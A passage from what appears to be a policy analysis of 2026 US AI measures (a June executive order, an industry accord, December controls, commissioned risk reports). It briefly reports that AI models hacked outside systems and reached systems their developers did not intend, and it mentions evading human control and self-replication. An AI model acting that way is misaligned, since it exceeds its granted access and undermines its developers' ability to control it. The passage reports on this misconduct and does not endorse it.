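The 2026 measures look mainly like responses to recent events. Cooper and colleagues connect the June order to reports that new models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale. Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. On the day the companies signed the accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The December controls address this kind of failure, in which a model gets into systems its developer did not intend it to reach.

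Homeland Security's report dealt mainly with people misusing models to make weapons, and NTIA's with the effects of publishing weights. Neither focused on the risk of a company losing control of its own model. Biden's order addressed that risk more directly. It listed evading human control among the abilities that made a model dangerous and required companies to report any tests for self-replication.

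Trump's officials have not credited the reports. In the purpose section of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump instead takes credit for removing the "bureaucratic constraints" that the previous administration had placed on developers. Levi and colleagues do see continuity with Biden, but trace the voluntary testing to promises that companies made to his White House in 2023, before the CBRN report. Government testing of models is best labelled *restated*.

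The administration has also started commissioning its own risk reports. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for one, according to the Associated Press. Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the 120 days began when Trump announced the task force, the report is due on 1 February 2027.
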